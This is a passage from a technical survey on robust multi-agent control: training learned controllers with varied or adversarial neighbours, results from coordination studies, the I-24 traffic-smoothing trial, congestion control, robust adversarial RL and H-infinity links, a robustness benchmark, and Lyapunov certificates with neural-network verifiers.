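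PopGen's agents had the highest average reward with unseen partners in all four games, though in rendezvous and Overcooked the spread between runs overlaps with that of the best competing method. When Teiletche and colleagues filled eight training slots in Overcooked with copies of only one or two partners, every resulting agent scored about zero with at least one unseen partner. With three or more distinct partners, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39, and the overall average levelled off after four. However, with an unseen partner that only fetched dishes and served soup, the full method's agent scored 53, while an agent from CoMeDi, an earlier method that deliberately trains partners with incompatible habits, scored 141.

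LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no overfitting to training partners. In their simulated task, two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. The agents learned separately but at the same time. The team's average reward was 125 with its training partners and 129 when a previously trained policy from a different algorithm replaced one member. They also tried rotating teammates trained with three algorithms. This took three times as many training steps, and the team scored 175 with the unseen teammate.

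LeRoy and Kolb argue that separate learning already provides variety, because each agent's teammates keep changing while it trains. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers call this nonstationarity and usually treat it as a nuisance. The argument is plausible, but the experiment is inconclusive. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, and LeRoy and Kolb conclude from their overlap that rotation gave no significant gain. However, judging whether the 45-point gain is real requires the number of test episodes, which they don't report. They also introduced only one unfamiliar teammate at a time, so most of the team still matched.

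### Partners that are slow and inconsistent

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) studies a setup closer to two controllers on one plant. In a simulated lunar lander, the learned agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. Neither can land alone, and both receive the same reward.

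The partners have human-like limits. A partner sees the lander 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, its key presses take effect 60 to 80 milliseconds after that, and it needs another 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start a new press. The delays vary from press to press and are occasionally long. Partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers trained 45 partners, each with its own average delays and sensitivity, then froze them and trained the agent with a randomly chosen one in each episode.

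They compared this agent with agents trained by three other methods. The first method used 45 partners from a population trained without such limits, the second used partners saved at three stages of their own training, and the third trained the agent and its partner together. They trained ten agents with each method and tested them with 15 new partners of each type, for 6,000 episodes per combination.

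| Training partners | Score with new partners of the same type | Score with the other three types | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed and inconsistent | 203 | 267 | +63 |
| Population without limits | 278 | 243 | −35 |
| Three stages of training | 280 | 233 | −48 |
| Learned together | 243 | 223 | −20 |

Only the agents trained with delayed partners did better with unfamiliar types than with familiar ones. But every agent did worst with delayed partners, so the agents trained with them started from the lowest score and had the most room to improve. Simmons and colleagues therefore also compared agents on partners that neither had trained with. In that comparison, the delay-trained agents scored about the same as those from the first two alternatives and beat only the agents that had learned together with a partner. With delayed partners, they beat the agents trained on saved stages by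 21 points, but their 10.5-point lead over the agents trained with the unlimited population was within the statistical uncertainty.

Training with delayed partners therefore did not lower agents' scores with competent partners, and it raised their scores with delayed partners at most modestly. The delayed partners also differed from one another far more than partners of the other types did. The standard deviation of agents' scores across delayed partners was above 100, compared with 7 to 29 for the other types. This makes delayed partners a useful test even for agents trained in another way.

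All three studies report average scores, which can be high even when the stability margin is small. On the one-line plant, controllers with gains of 0.5 and 1.4 settle after every disturbance, but raising both gains by 6% makes the pair diverge. An engineer can use the same grid of partners and measure each pair's gain and delay margins instead of its reward.

### What to vary in a simulated neighbour

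Gain is the obvious feature to randomize, but a neighbour can differ from its model in other ways. The policy in the table below is the one that learned u = −0.5x. A deadband is a range of small errors that a controller ignores, and saturation is a limit on the size of its action.

| Change | Neighbour alone | Neighbour and policy together |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's gain rises from 0.5 to 1.6 | settles | diverges, ×−1.1 per step |
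| Readings reach both controllers one step late; neighbour's gain stays at 0.5 | settles | oscillates forever, repeating every six steps |
| Neighbour has gain 0.9 but updates only every second step | settles | diverges, ×−1.1 every two steps |
| Neighbour has gain 1.6 and ignores errors up to 1 | settles | settles after disturbances below 16, diverges above |
| Neighbour has gain 1.6 and its action can't exceed 1 | settles | swings between +0.67 and −0.67 forever |

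The neighbour in the deadband row responds only to the part of the error beyond 1, so the result in that row depends on the size of the disturbance, and training and testing have to include large disturbances. Saturation keeps the swings bounded, as it did for the four pumps at full flow.

Some training episodes should have the neighbouring controller switched off. The policy that learned u = +0.1x fails only in that case, and on an unstable plant, losing a neighbour can leave too little total gain to stabilise it. The neighbour should also change partway through some episodes. A policy with memory may identify its neighbour in the first few steps and then rely on that estimate, so a simulator that changes neighbours only between episodes never tests how the policy performs when the estimate becomes wrong.

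Adaptation is the hardest feature to simulate. Suppose the neighbour also infers its partner's gain and sets its own to 1 minus that. If the policy's gain starts at 0.5 and the neighbour's at 1.6, they switch at the same moment to −0.6 and 0.5. The total falls from 2.1 to −0.1, and the multiplier changes from −1.1 to 1.1. One step later, both gains return to their starting values. The error keeps growing by 10% per step, although either rule would have cancelled it if the other controller's gain had stayed fixed.

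Picking neighbours at random gives rare but dangerous combinations little weight, and one alternative is to train with the worst neighbour in the range.

### Setting the ranges from field data

Simmons and colleagues set the ranges for their partners' delays and sensitivities from published measurements of human reactions and perception. They used a single random number to set each partner's sensitivity to both speed and tilt, so a partner who was more sensitive to one was also more sensitive to the other. Drawing each parameter separately would have produced combinations that few people have. For engineered neighbours, the equivalent is to fit all the parameters of each installed unit together, then pick units at random and use each one's full set of parameters.

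On the one-line plant, an engineer can estimate only the total k + c from a log of x alone. To separate k from c, the engineer has to record the neighbour's action or change the policy's gain and watch how the total responds. Logs also cover only the settings that operators have used so far. If a neighbour has run at 0.5 for ten years, its data suggest a narrow range around 0.5, but its manual may allow 1.6. The training range should therefore include the permitted settings as well.

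Simmons and colleagues compared their simulated partners with 20 people who each flew the lander alone for ten episodes. They combined 22 features of play into one distance, which is zero for identical groups. The delayed partners were 4.1 from the human players, closer than agents without limits, which were 7.4 away. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart, so the delayed partners were still easy to tell from people.

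The delayed partners matched people much better on some features than on others. They held a side thruster for 280 milliseconds on average, against 299 for people and 47 for unlimited agents. But people took 286 milliseconds to start correcting a tilt, while the delayed partners took only 131, slightly less than the 146 of the unlimited agents, which have no delay. This reaction time is the delay that reduces a loop's phase margin, so it is probably the most important of the 22 features for stability. The delayed partners may react this quickly because they can still see the lander's rate of rotation clearly and can infer its tilt from that, which Simmons and colleagues raise as a limitation.

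The researchers also limited the check to solo play so that any difference would come from the controller itself. The check therefore doesn't show how people respond when somebody else is firing the main engine.

### Why a recording can't replace a neighbour

Replaying recorded actions is an easy way to put a realistic neighbour in a simulator. These actions suited the errors the neighbour measured at the time, but in the simulator they no longer depend on x.

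Suppose an engineer records a neighbour with a gain of 1.2 that controls the one-line plant alone against random disturbances. If the recording is replayed in a simulator with disturbances of the same size, the neighbour's actions only add to those disturbances, so the policy learns to correct most of the error itself, and its best fixed gain is about 0.9. The total gain beside the live neighbour is 2.1, and the pair diverges. If the simulated neighbour had reacted to x, the policy would have learned a gain of −0.2, for a total of 1.

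Even a reactive model that predicts the neighbour's actions well can lead to the wrong conclusion about stability. If the real neighbour has a gain of 1.6 and the model has 1.52, an error of 5%, then a policy with a gain of 0.45 is stable in the simulator, where the total is 1.97, but unstable on the plant, where it is 2.05. The engineer therefore needs to compare the whole simulated loop with the whole real one. One way is to inject the same test signal into both, with the neighbour running, and compare the size and lag of the response at each frequency. Another is to raise the policy's gain in small steps in both and compare how quickly disturbances die away.

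### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

On a busy highway, cars often slow to a stop and start again for no visible reason, and these stop-and-go waves travel backwards through the traffic. From 14 to 18 November 2022, a group of universities ran 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville to test whether a small number of automated cars could smooth the waves (Vanderbilt University, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*). The cars ran various control algorithms, and the group expected them to make up 1% to 3% of the traffic, or one car for every 30 to 100 human drivers (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, 2023).

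*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers. The one used on the road chooses the speed and gap settings of the car's factory adaptive cruise control, which then follows the car in front. It does not control the engine or brakes itself. The policy therefore interacts with both the factory controller, which carries out its commands, and the human drivers, who react to how the car moves.

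Their simulator had a single lane. The first car replayed a real drive that an instrumented car had recorded on the same highway, and simulated vehicles followed it. Jang and colleagues trained with one automated car and a line of human drivers behind it. Replay is reasonable for the car in front, because drivers mostly respond to the traffic ahead of them and not to the car behind. The followers do react to the policy, so they need a model. Each simulated driver accelerated at

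a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)),

where v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the next car, Δv is how fast that gap is closing, and s* is the gap the driver wants. The simulated drivers liked to travel at v₀ = 35 metres per second, with a time gap T of 1.24 seconds and a minimum gap s₀ of 2 metres. The acceleration and braking constants a and b were 1.3 and 2.0 metres per second squared.

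Jang and colleagues chose these values so that waves grow from car to car, which traffic researchers call string instability. In the formula linearized at 10 metres per second, each driver enlarges a small speed wave with a period of about 40 seconds by roughly 1%, so 24 drivers in a row enlarge it by about 26%. To stop the wave from growing, the automated car in front of each such line has to shrink it by at least 21%. If real drivers enlarged the wave by 3% each, 24 of them would double it, and the automated car would have to halve it.

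This makes the simulated drivers' settings important. Jang and colleagues used the same set for both of their learned controllers, so the variety in training came mainly from the recorded drives. They note that factory cruise controls can also produce such waves, and a line of cars using them would have its own amplification. Some evidence suggests that a policy can cope with traffic it was not trained on. In an earlier simulation of a California freeway, a policy trained with 10% automated cars and one downstream speed limit reduced fuel use by 25%, and kept a clear advantage over human drivers at other shares of automated cars and other speed limits.

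A single-lane simulation also leaves out lane changes. An automated car smooths a traffic wave by leaving a larger gap in front, which gives other drivers room to cut in. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore adds a lane-changing model calibrated on data.

The automated cars also received target speeds from a central server, based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. Three minutes is more than four periods of a 40-second wave, so these targets could help with slow changes in congestion, but the policy had to rely on the car directly in front to time its response to a single wave.

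These results come from simulations of the controller that Jang and colleagues deployed, with 4% of cars automated. The ranges cover two versions of the central speed planner.

| Simulated traffic | Change in miles per gallon | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | +3% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | +21% to +30% | −2% |
| Free-flowing traffic | about 0 | about 0 |

The deployed controller combined one policy for low speeds and one for high speeds. The low-speed policy raised fuel economy by more than a third in free-flowing traffic, but it did this by cutting the average speed by 28% or more.

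Before the 100-car test, the group had put four cars with learned controllers on the same highway. Jang and colleagues report a fuel saving of about 11% for that work, but this figure comes from simulation, so it doesn't measure how well the controllers transfer to real traffic. To check the simulator, they replayed the speeds of the cars that had driven in front of the four automated cars, and they report a small gap between simulated and real behaviour. This comparison tests how an automated car responds to the car in front, but it doesn't test the human drivers behind, whose reactions produce most of the fuel saving.

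Engineers have tested hand-written controllers among real drivers. In a closed-track experiment that Jang and colleagues cite, 21 people drove in a circle until stop-and-go waves formed, and switching one car to an explicit controller reduced fuel use by 20% to 40%. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* reports that one of the 100 cars on Interstate 24, running a model-based controller, dissipated a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. Cameras along the highway recorded the cars around it, providing the kind of data needed to check a model of the drivers behind it. One wave is limited evidence, however, because some waves fade without help.

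### Senders on a shared link

Computers that send data over the same internet link also share a plant, the link's capacity. Each one runs a congestion controller that sets how many packets it keeps in flight. The classic rule, Reno, raises this number by one each round trip and halves it whenever a packet is lost. A learned controller replaces this rule with a policy trained to send as much data as possible while keeping delay and loss low.

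How a Reno sender reacts to loss follows from its rule. Its number of packets in flight climbs from W/2 to W over W/2 round trips, during which it sends about 3W²/8 packets and loses one. If a fraction p of packets is lost, then p = 8/(3W²), and the average number in flight is

¾W = √(3/(2p)).

Two Reno senders on a link that carries 100 packets per round trip share it equally at a loss rate of 0.06%. If a learned sender that tolerates a loss rate of 1% replaces one of them, the remaining Reno sender falls to about 12 packets per round trip, leaving 88 for the learned sender. If the learned sender tolerates 5%, the Reno sender gets only 5 or 6 packets.

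If a training simulator includes a live Reno sender and the reward counts only the policy's own traffic and a mild loss penalty, the policy can learn to cause losses so that its neighbour slows down. It can't learn this from replayed Reno traffic, because the recorded 50 packets per round trip never shrink and any extra packets are lost. Training with a reactive neighbour therefore requires a reward that also counts the harm done to that neighbour.

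A learned sender trained alone to keep delays short can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the link can also hold 100 waiting packets in a queue. A Reno sender keeps sending more until this queue overflows, so its packets in flight swing between 100 and 200 and the queue swings between 0 and 100. If the learned sender holds back whenever more than 10 packets are waiting, it will hold back about 90% of the time. It could use the whole link in training and get almost none of it when sharing with Reno.

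Many copies of one learned sender can also destabilize the queue, which accumulates packets the way the tank accumulates water. Standard senders in Åström and Murray's router model respond more weakly as others join, but training a policy alone does not teach it to do this. If the policy corrects the whole error in the queue at every step, as the best policy for the one-line plant does without a neighbour, a second copy brings the total gain to 2, the stability limit. The simulator should therefore also vary the number of copies on the link.

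## Training against a worst-case opponent

A simulator that picks neighbours at random gives little weight to a rare one, even if it makes the plant diverge. Suppose that on the one-line plant from the previous section, x(next) = x + u + n, the neighbour is off 90% of the time and follows n = −1.6x otherwise. If the policy is u = −kx, the average squared error after one step, as a multiple of x², is

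0.9(1 − k)² + 0.1(0.6 + k)².

The best gain by this measure is k = 0.84, which removes 84% of the error at each step while the neighbour is off. When the neighbour is on, the two controllers together multiply the error by −1.44 at each step, so the swings grow by 44% per step.

Robust training instead judges each policy by the model on which it does worst. Here that means choosing k to minimize the larger of |1 − k| and |0.6 + k|, which gives k = 0.2. The error then shrinks by 20% per step whether the neighbour is on or off. But with the neighbour off, this policy takes 21 steps to bring the error below 1% of its starting value, compared with three for the policy with k = 0.84.

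In general, the robust objective is

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P),

where J(π, P) is the average total reward of policy π when the plant behaves like model P, and 𝒫 is the set of models the designer wants to cover. A compromise is to average over only the worst cases, which statisticians call the conditional value at risk. The table applies it to the one-line plant.

| What training minimizes | Gain k | Factor per step, neighbour off | Factor per step, neighbour on |
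|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 0.84 | 0.16 | −1.44 |
| Average over the worst half | 0.68 | 0.32 | −1.28 |
| Average over the worst quarter | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.96 |
| The single worst case | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

Training on the average does poorly partly because it counts the error over only one step, while divergence builds up over many. If training sums the squared error over long episodes and the neighbour stays either on or off throughout each one, the gain that does best on average is about 0.30. That policy is stable with the neighbour on or off, but it diverges if an operator raises the neighbour's gain from 1.6 to just over 1.7. The worst-case policy stays stable for any neighbour gain below 1.8.

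### An opponent that learns

On a realistic plant, finding the worst model for a given policy is a hard search in itself. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave this job to a second learning agent, the adversary, which pushes on the simulated robot. They reasoned that a modelling error has the same effect as an extra force: a floor with more friction than expected, for example, acts like a push against the foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Training proceeds as follows:

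1. Both agents start with random network weights.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the policy trains against it for several updates.
3. The policy stays fixed while the adversary trains against it for several updates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither agent improves.

The designer limits the size of the adversary's force. If the limit is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher limit concentrates training on worse cases, but if the limit is very high, the policy can't do the task at all, so it learns nothing.

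Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task on five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot whose foot the adversary could push. On four of the tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average reward than standard training even when nothing disturbed the robot. The fifth, balancing a pole, was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The best single policies differed less, with adversarial training ahead on two tasks and level or slightly behind on three. Adversarial training had a clearer advantage when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the floor's friction after training.

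An adversary with a fixed force limit is a poor model of a neighbouring controller. Suppose the policy trains on the one-line plant with the neighbour off, against an adversary that can add any amount up to F at each step. The best policy is k = 1, which keeps the error within F after the first step. If the neighbour then switches on with a gain of 1.6, the error grows by 60% per step. The neighbour's action grows with the error, whereas the adversary's was capped at F, so training never exposed the policy to the feedback that makes the pair unstable. Process noise failed to improve the margin on Doyle's plant for much the same reason.

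### The link to H-infinity control

Pinto and colleagues took their idea from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that dates from the 1980s. Its goal is a controller that minimizes the loop's L2 gain, the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy. For a linear system, this gain equals the peak of the frequency response, called the H-infinity norm. The disturbance can be any signal, including one that depends on the plant's state, so a neighbouring controller's unexpected behaviour counts as a disturbance.

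To apply this to the one-line plant, assume a neighbour with a gain of 0.8, the middle of the range from 0 to 1.6, and call any departure from that w:

x(next) = (0.2 − k)x + w.

The L2 gain from w to x is 1/(1 − |0.2 − k|), which has its minimum of 1 at k = 0.2. The loop is then stable for every w with less energy than x. This covers all neighbours with gains between −0.2 and 1.8, even if their gains change at every step. The worst-case search also found k = 0.2.

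The size of the adversary's budget connects this design to the regulators of the second section. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) considers a linear plant with both random noise and an adversary of limited average power. The best controller is ordinary LQR when there is no adversary, the H-infinity controller when there is an adversary but no noise, and something between the two when both are present.

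### When alternating training destabilizes a linear plant

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied the alternating procedure to linear plants, where they could compute the right answer. One of their examples has a single state:

x(next) = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w.

The policy is u = −Kx and the adversary is w = −Lx. The policy's loss at each step is x² + u² − 2.0736w², which is also the adversary's reward. The last term penalizes the adversary for disturbing the plant and replaces a hard limit on force.

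The starting policy, K = −4.6, looks safe because it multiplies the error by 0.63 per step when the adversary does nothing. Training the adversary against it made the loop unstable. As the adversary pushes the loop towards instability, the policy's penalty for the growing state exceeds the adversary's penalty for the disturbance. The adversary's payoff therefore rises without limit, so it has no best disturbance.

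A better starting point did not fix the problem by itself. With K = −6.6, the adversary settled at L = −2.56 and the loop stayed stable, but training the policy against that frozen adversary then destabilized the loop. The frozen adversary's disturbance is proportional to x, so it incurs a penalty of about 13.6x² at every step, which is added to the policy's reward. Once the policy's own cost is lower than that, letting the state grow increases its net reward.

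Zhang and colleagues prove that a different order of updates avoids both failures. The adversary trains until it reaches its best response, the policy takes one small step, and the cycle repeats. The starting policy must already be robust, meaning that the H-infinity norm from the weighted disturbance to the policy's cost is below 1. On this plant, the norm is 1.33 for K = −4.6 and 0.95 for K = −6.6. With a robust start and small enough steps, every later policy is also robust, and the process converges to the equilibrium, K = −5.50.

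The one-line plant shows why the small step matters. Suppose the adversary can set the neighbour's gain to 0 or 1.6, and each agent trains to its best response before the other moves. Against 1.6, the best policy is k = −0.6. The adversary then switches the neighbour off, and the best policy becomes k = 1. The adversary switches the neighbour back on, and training alternates between these two policies forever. With either policy, the system diverges when the neighbour has the gain that the policy was not just trained against. With small steps, k moves up when the adversary picks 0 and down when it picks 1.6, and ends up close to 0.2.

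If no robust starting policy is available, the designer can make one. Zhang and colleagues changed the gain slightly in each direction, estimated the norm each time and moved the gain in the direction that lowered the norm. From a starting gain of K = −4.6, this method brought the norm below 1, after which even plain alternation with single updates converged quickly. Their proof covers linear plants with a fully measured state and exact gradients. They expect the problems to be worse when training has to estimate gradients from samples, as it does with deep networks.

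Later work on neural policies reports similar difficulties. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that on plants that are hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and that too strong an adversary can make the policy less robust. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) warns that training can become highly unstable if the adversary changes too quickly, and adds that designers usually update the adversary more often than the policy in each cycle. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that alternating between the two takes about twice as many training steps.

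Fictitious self-play also stops the cycling, by training the policy against the adversary's average past behaviour as well as its latest. On the one-line plant, if the adversary has chosen each neighbour half the time, the best policy is exactly k = 0.2. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* that a purely adversarial contest can make policies overly cautious. Their version lets the policy anticipate the adversary's response and keeps the adversary's challenges solvable.

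### Several uncertain parts at once

H-infinity design treats the whole disturbance as one block. In a plant with two neighbouring controllers, the part of the disturbance that represents one can therefore depend on what the other measures. Real controllers usually don't have access to each other's measurements, so the design gives up performance to guard against cases that never occur.

Mu-synthesis keeps the uncertain parts separate and looks for the controller with the smallest level γ. A controller achieves level γ if, for every combination of separate uncertain parts with L2 gains up to 1/γ, the loop stays stable and amplifies outside disturbances by at most γ. The usual method, DK-iteration, multiplies the signals entering each uncertain part by a constant and divides the signals leaving it by the same constant. These constants cancel when the parts are separate and linear, but they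 change the H-infinity norm, and the smallest norm over all constants gives an upper bound on γ. DK-iteration alternates between finding the best controller for fixed constants (the K-step) and the best constants for a fixed controller (the D-step).

*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) does this without a model of the plant. It uses the double-loop adversarial training above for the K-step and small trial changes for the D-step. On two masses joined by a spring, with 25% uncertainty in each of two motors, the result came within 2% of the model-based method's bound. The computation took about 25 minutes on a laptop, much longer than the model-based method. The algorithm has no convergence guarantee, needs a stabilizing controller to start from, and assumes that the controller measures the full state. *Model-Free μ-Synthesis*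 (2024) extends the approach to controllers that measure only part of the state, and its direct search over policies beat DK-iteration in some cases.

### A benchmark of robust methods

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of robust training methods so far. Its library has 23 algorithms: six standard, 15 robust, and two robust ones that also respect a safety limit. Some learn online, by acting in a simulator, and others offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. The researchers trained each policy, froze it, and tested it under 273 altered conditions, with five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition on the standard tasks.

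The main comparison covered 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the conditions on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Chen, Hu and colleagues sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity, body shape or motor strength was wrong by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. On a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy's score and 100 a strong reference policy's, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as conditions got worse.

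Some of that lead comes from the underlying standard algorithms, which vary in strength. A robust method usually adds something to one of these algorithms. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard method | Gain over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| Online, changes the training environment | +9.6 | +6.6 |
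| Offline, changes the learning rule | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | +7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, trains on generated futures | +9.8 | +2.5 |

Each entry in the last column is based on only one to three methods. Training budgets also differed, with about 5 million steps for one family of online methods and 2 million for its base algorithm.

Chen, Hu and colleagues found that the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. In tests on the hopping robot, domain randomization, which targets changes in the plant, did best under those changes and also under delay. A method that trains against corrupted observations did best under corrupted observations and also under altered actions. Pinto and colleagues' adversarial method also targets changes in the plant, but domain randomization outperformed it there. The two methods used different base algorithms,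 so this result doesn't show that training against an adversary is worse than training on random draws.

On the hopping robot, the researchers tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline one with actions delayed by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds). Delay alone lowered the score by about two thirds, because a late action makes the robot fall instead of just slowing it. Only changes to the plant lowered it more.

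The benchmark also included a test of five methods on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with action delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest return under other difficult conditions stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes. SPiDR, a method that randomizes the simulator and penalizes actions whose outcomes vary across the randomized versions, kept both return and survival high. On a second task, drawer opening, SPiDR and plain domain randomization both succeeded 99.6% of the time, but SPiDR stayed within the joint-strain limit in 84% of episodes and plain randomization in none. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of stability, even among policies trained for robustness. The benchmark did not measure gain or delay margins, and no second controller shared any of the plants.

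### When the real neighbour is outside the set

The robust objective gives no protection against models outside 𝒫, which here covers neighbour gains up to 1.6 with no delay. Under the worst-case policy for the one-line plant, k = 0.2, the error diverges once the neighbour's gain passes 1.8. A delay can also make the pair unstable when the neighbour's gain is well inside the training range. If readings reach both controllers one step late, the pair is stable only while the two gains add up to less than 1. With a neighbour gain of 1.0, the total is 1.2 and the error grows by about 10% per step.

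The shrinking lead in the benchmark fits this. For the walking robots, domain randomization drew gravity, body shape and motor strength from within 10% of their normal values, so every test level after the mildest was outside the training range. The adversary could push on the robots' feet with 5 newtons, while one test disturbance was a 60-newton push on the body.

Making the set larger does not always help. If the neighbour's gain can be anything from 0 to some maximum c, the best fixed gain is 1 − c/2, and the worst-case factor per step is c/2. A wider range therefore slows the response whenever the neighbour is off or its gain is low, and once c reaches 2, as in the previous section, no fixed gain works. A policy trained only on the extreme cases can also do badly on mild ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which policies trained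 against an attack of one fixed strength were robust at that strength, but much less so against considerably weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the strength at random up to a maximum made policies robust over a wider range. A designer should therefore vary the adversary's limit between episodes.

### When the neighbour changes faster than the adversary did

The set also specifies how fast the neighbour's gain can change. Suppose the adversary picks the neighbour's gain c at the start of each episode and can't change it until the next. The policy with memory from the previous section then infers c, sets its own gain to 1 − c, and removes the whole error by the second step, whichever c the adversary picked.

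Now suppose that the real neighbour's gain switches between 0 and 1.6 at every step. The policy responds to the previous setting, so it uses a gain of 1 when the neighbour is at 1.6, and −0.6 when the neighbour is off. The error grows by 60% per step, while the fixed gain of 0.2 would still shrink it by 20%. On this idealized plant, the neighbour has to switch at every step to sustain this growth, because the policy needs only one step to identify a constant gain. With noisy measurements the policy would need longer, so slower changes could also make the error grow. If the adversary can change the neighbour's gain at every step of training, the policy's estimate doesn't reliably predict the next gain, and the policy learns to stay near 0.2.

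An engineer can look for such weaknesses by freezing the finished policy and training a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did in one of their tests. One new adversary may not be enough. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes a learned policy that steers a wind farm's turbines to raise total power, and adversaries that learn to corrupt the policy's sensor readings. The policy performed very well with clean readings and against one adversary, but against four others the farm produced barely more power than it would have without steering. The adversaries came from different training procedures, and self-play produced the strongest one, so the choice of procedure affects how hard the test is.

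## Certifying one loop: Lyapunov functions and quadratic constraints

When an adversary fails to destabilize a policy, a stronger one might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence proves that the loop is stable for every case in a stated set, as long as the real plant matches the model in the proof. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that decreases along every trajectory until the plant reaches its target.

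### A certificate that contains a margin

With no neighbour, the policy u = −0.5x on the one-line plant gives x(next) = 0.5x. Let V = x², which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Each step multiplies V by 0.25, so the error shrinks to zero from any starting point.

If a neighbour that follows n = −cx is added, each step multiplies V by (0.5 − c)², which is below 1 for any c between −0.5 and 1.5. The same V therefore proves stability for every neighbour in this range, which gives a stability margin. It also covers a neighbour whose gain changes at every step within this range, because V still falls each time. If a designer wants V to at least halve at each step, the gain must stay between about −0.2 and 1.2.

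Some certificates hold only for certain starting states. Suppose the plant is unstable, with x(next) = 1.2x + u, and the policy is u = −0.7x, but the actuator limits u to between −1 and 1. Near the target, x = 0, the error halves at each step. From x = 6, the plant adds 1.2 to the error and the actuator removes only 1, so the error grows. The Lyapunov function V = x² falls only while x lies between −5 and 5. These starting states, from which the loop returns to its target, form the region of attraction. If a second controller adds 0.1x to the input, the region shrinks to between about −3.3 and 3.3. Near the target the error still falls by 40% per step, so a test with small disturbances would not reveal that the region had shrunk.

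With several state variables, a trajectory can leave the region where V falls, so finding that region isn't enough. The usual remedy is to pick a level β for which the whole set V ≤ β lies inside the region. V can't rise there, so no trajectory that starts in the set can leave it.

### Learning a Lyapunov function and searching for counterexamples

For a nonlinear plant, engineers can rarely write down a good V by hand. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to be V, together with the controller. Their method alternates between two programs:

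1. The learner draws sample states and adjusts both V and the controller to reduce a penalty. The penalty grows when V is negative, when V rises along the plant's motion, and when V is not zero at the target.
2. The falsifier searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions, and adds any that it finds to the learner's samples.

Training ends when the falsifier finds no such state. Its solver can raise false alarms but never misses a real violation, so this result proves that none exists. In tasks such as drone landing and balancing a jointed robot, Chang and colleagues certified much larger regions of attraction than LQR or methods with a polynomial V. However, their controllers were almost always linear and started from the LQR solution. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) also used a neural network for the controller and was tested on an inverted pendulum and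 simulated quadrotors.

*PolarNet* (2026) describes an alternative that works outwards from the target. The method estimates the current region of attraction, trains on that region and a band around it, and repeats these steps so that the region grows without breaking into pieces.

The search for violations is the slow part. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that general-purpose solvers scale poorly partly because they make little use of graphics cards. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds a formula over a region and splits the region when the bound is too loose. For the loop x(next) = 0.5x, suppose the verifier has to show that x² − (0.5x)² is positive for x between 1 and 2 without simplifying the formula. On this interval, x² is at least 1 and (0.5x)² is at most 1, so the difference is at least 0, which doesn't prove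 that it is positive. If the verifier splits the interval at 1.5, the difference is at least 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375 on the lower half and at least 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 on the upper half, so it is positive on the whole interval.

The real verifier bounds each operation with straight lines, which are tighter than these constants, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once. It reports a condition as verified, falsified or unknown. "Unknown" can mean that it ran out of time, so the policy may still be stable.

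Splitting can't reach the target itself. With the simple bounds above, an interval that starts at a passes only if it ends before 2a, so ten intervals can cover 0.001 to 1, but no finite number can reach zero. Verifiers therefore leave out a small region around the target. Chang and colleagues regard disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. If the policy is smooth there, an engineer can cover the region by computing ordinary linear margins at the target.

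### Replacing the network with inequalities

Another way to prove that V falls is to replace each hard-to-analyse part of the loop with an inequality that it always satisfies. Such an inequality on the part's inputs and outputs, summed over time, is called an integral quadratic constraint.

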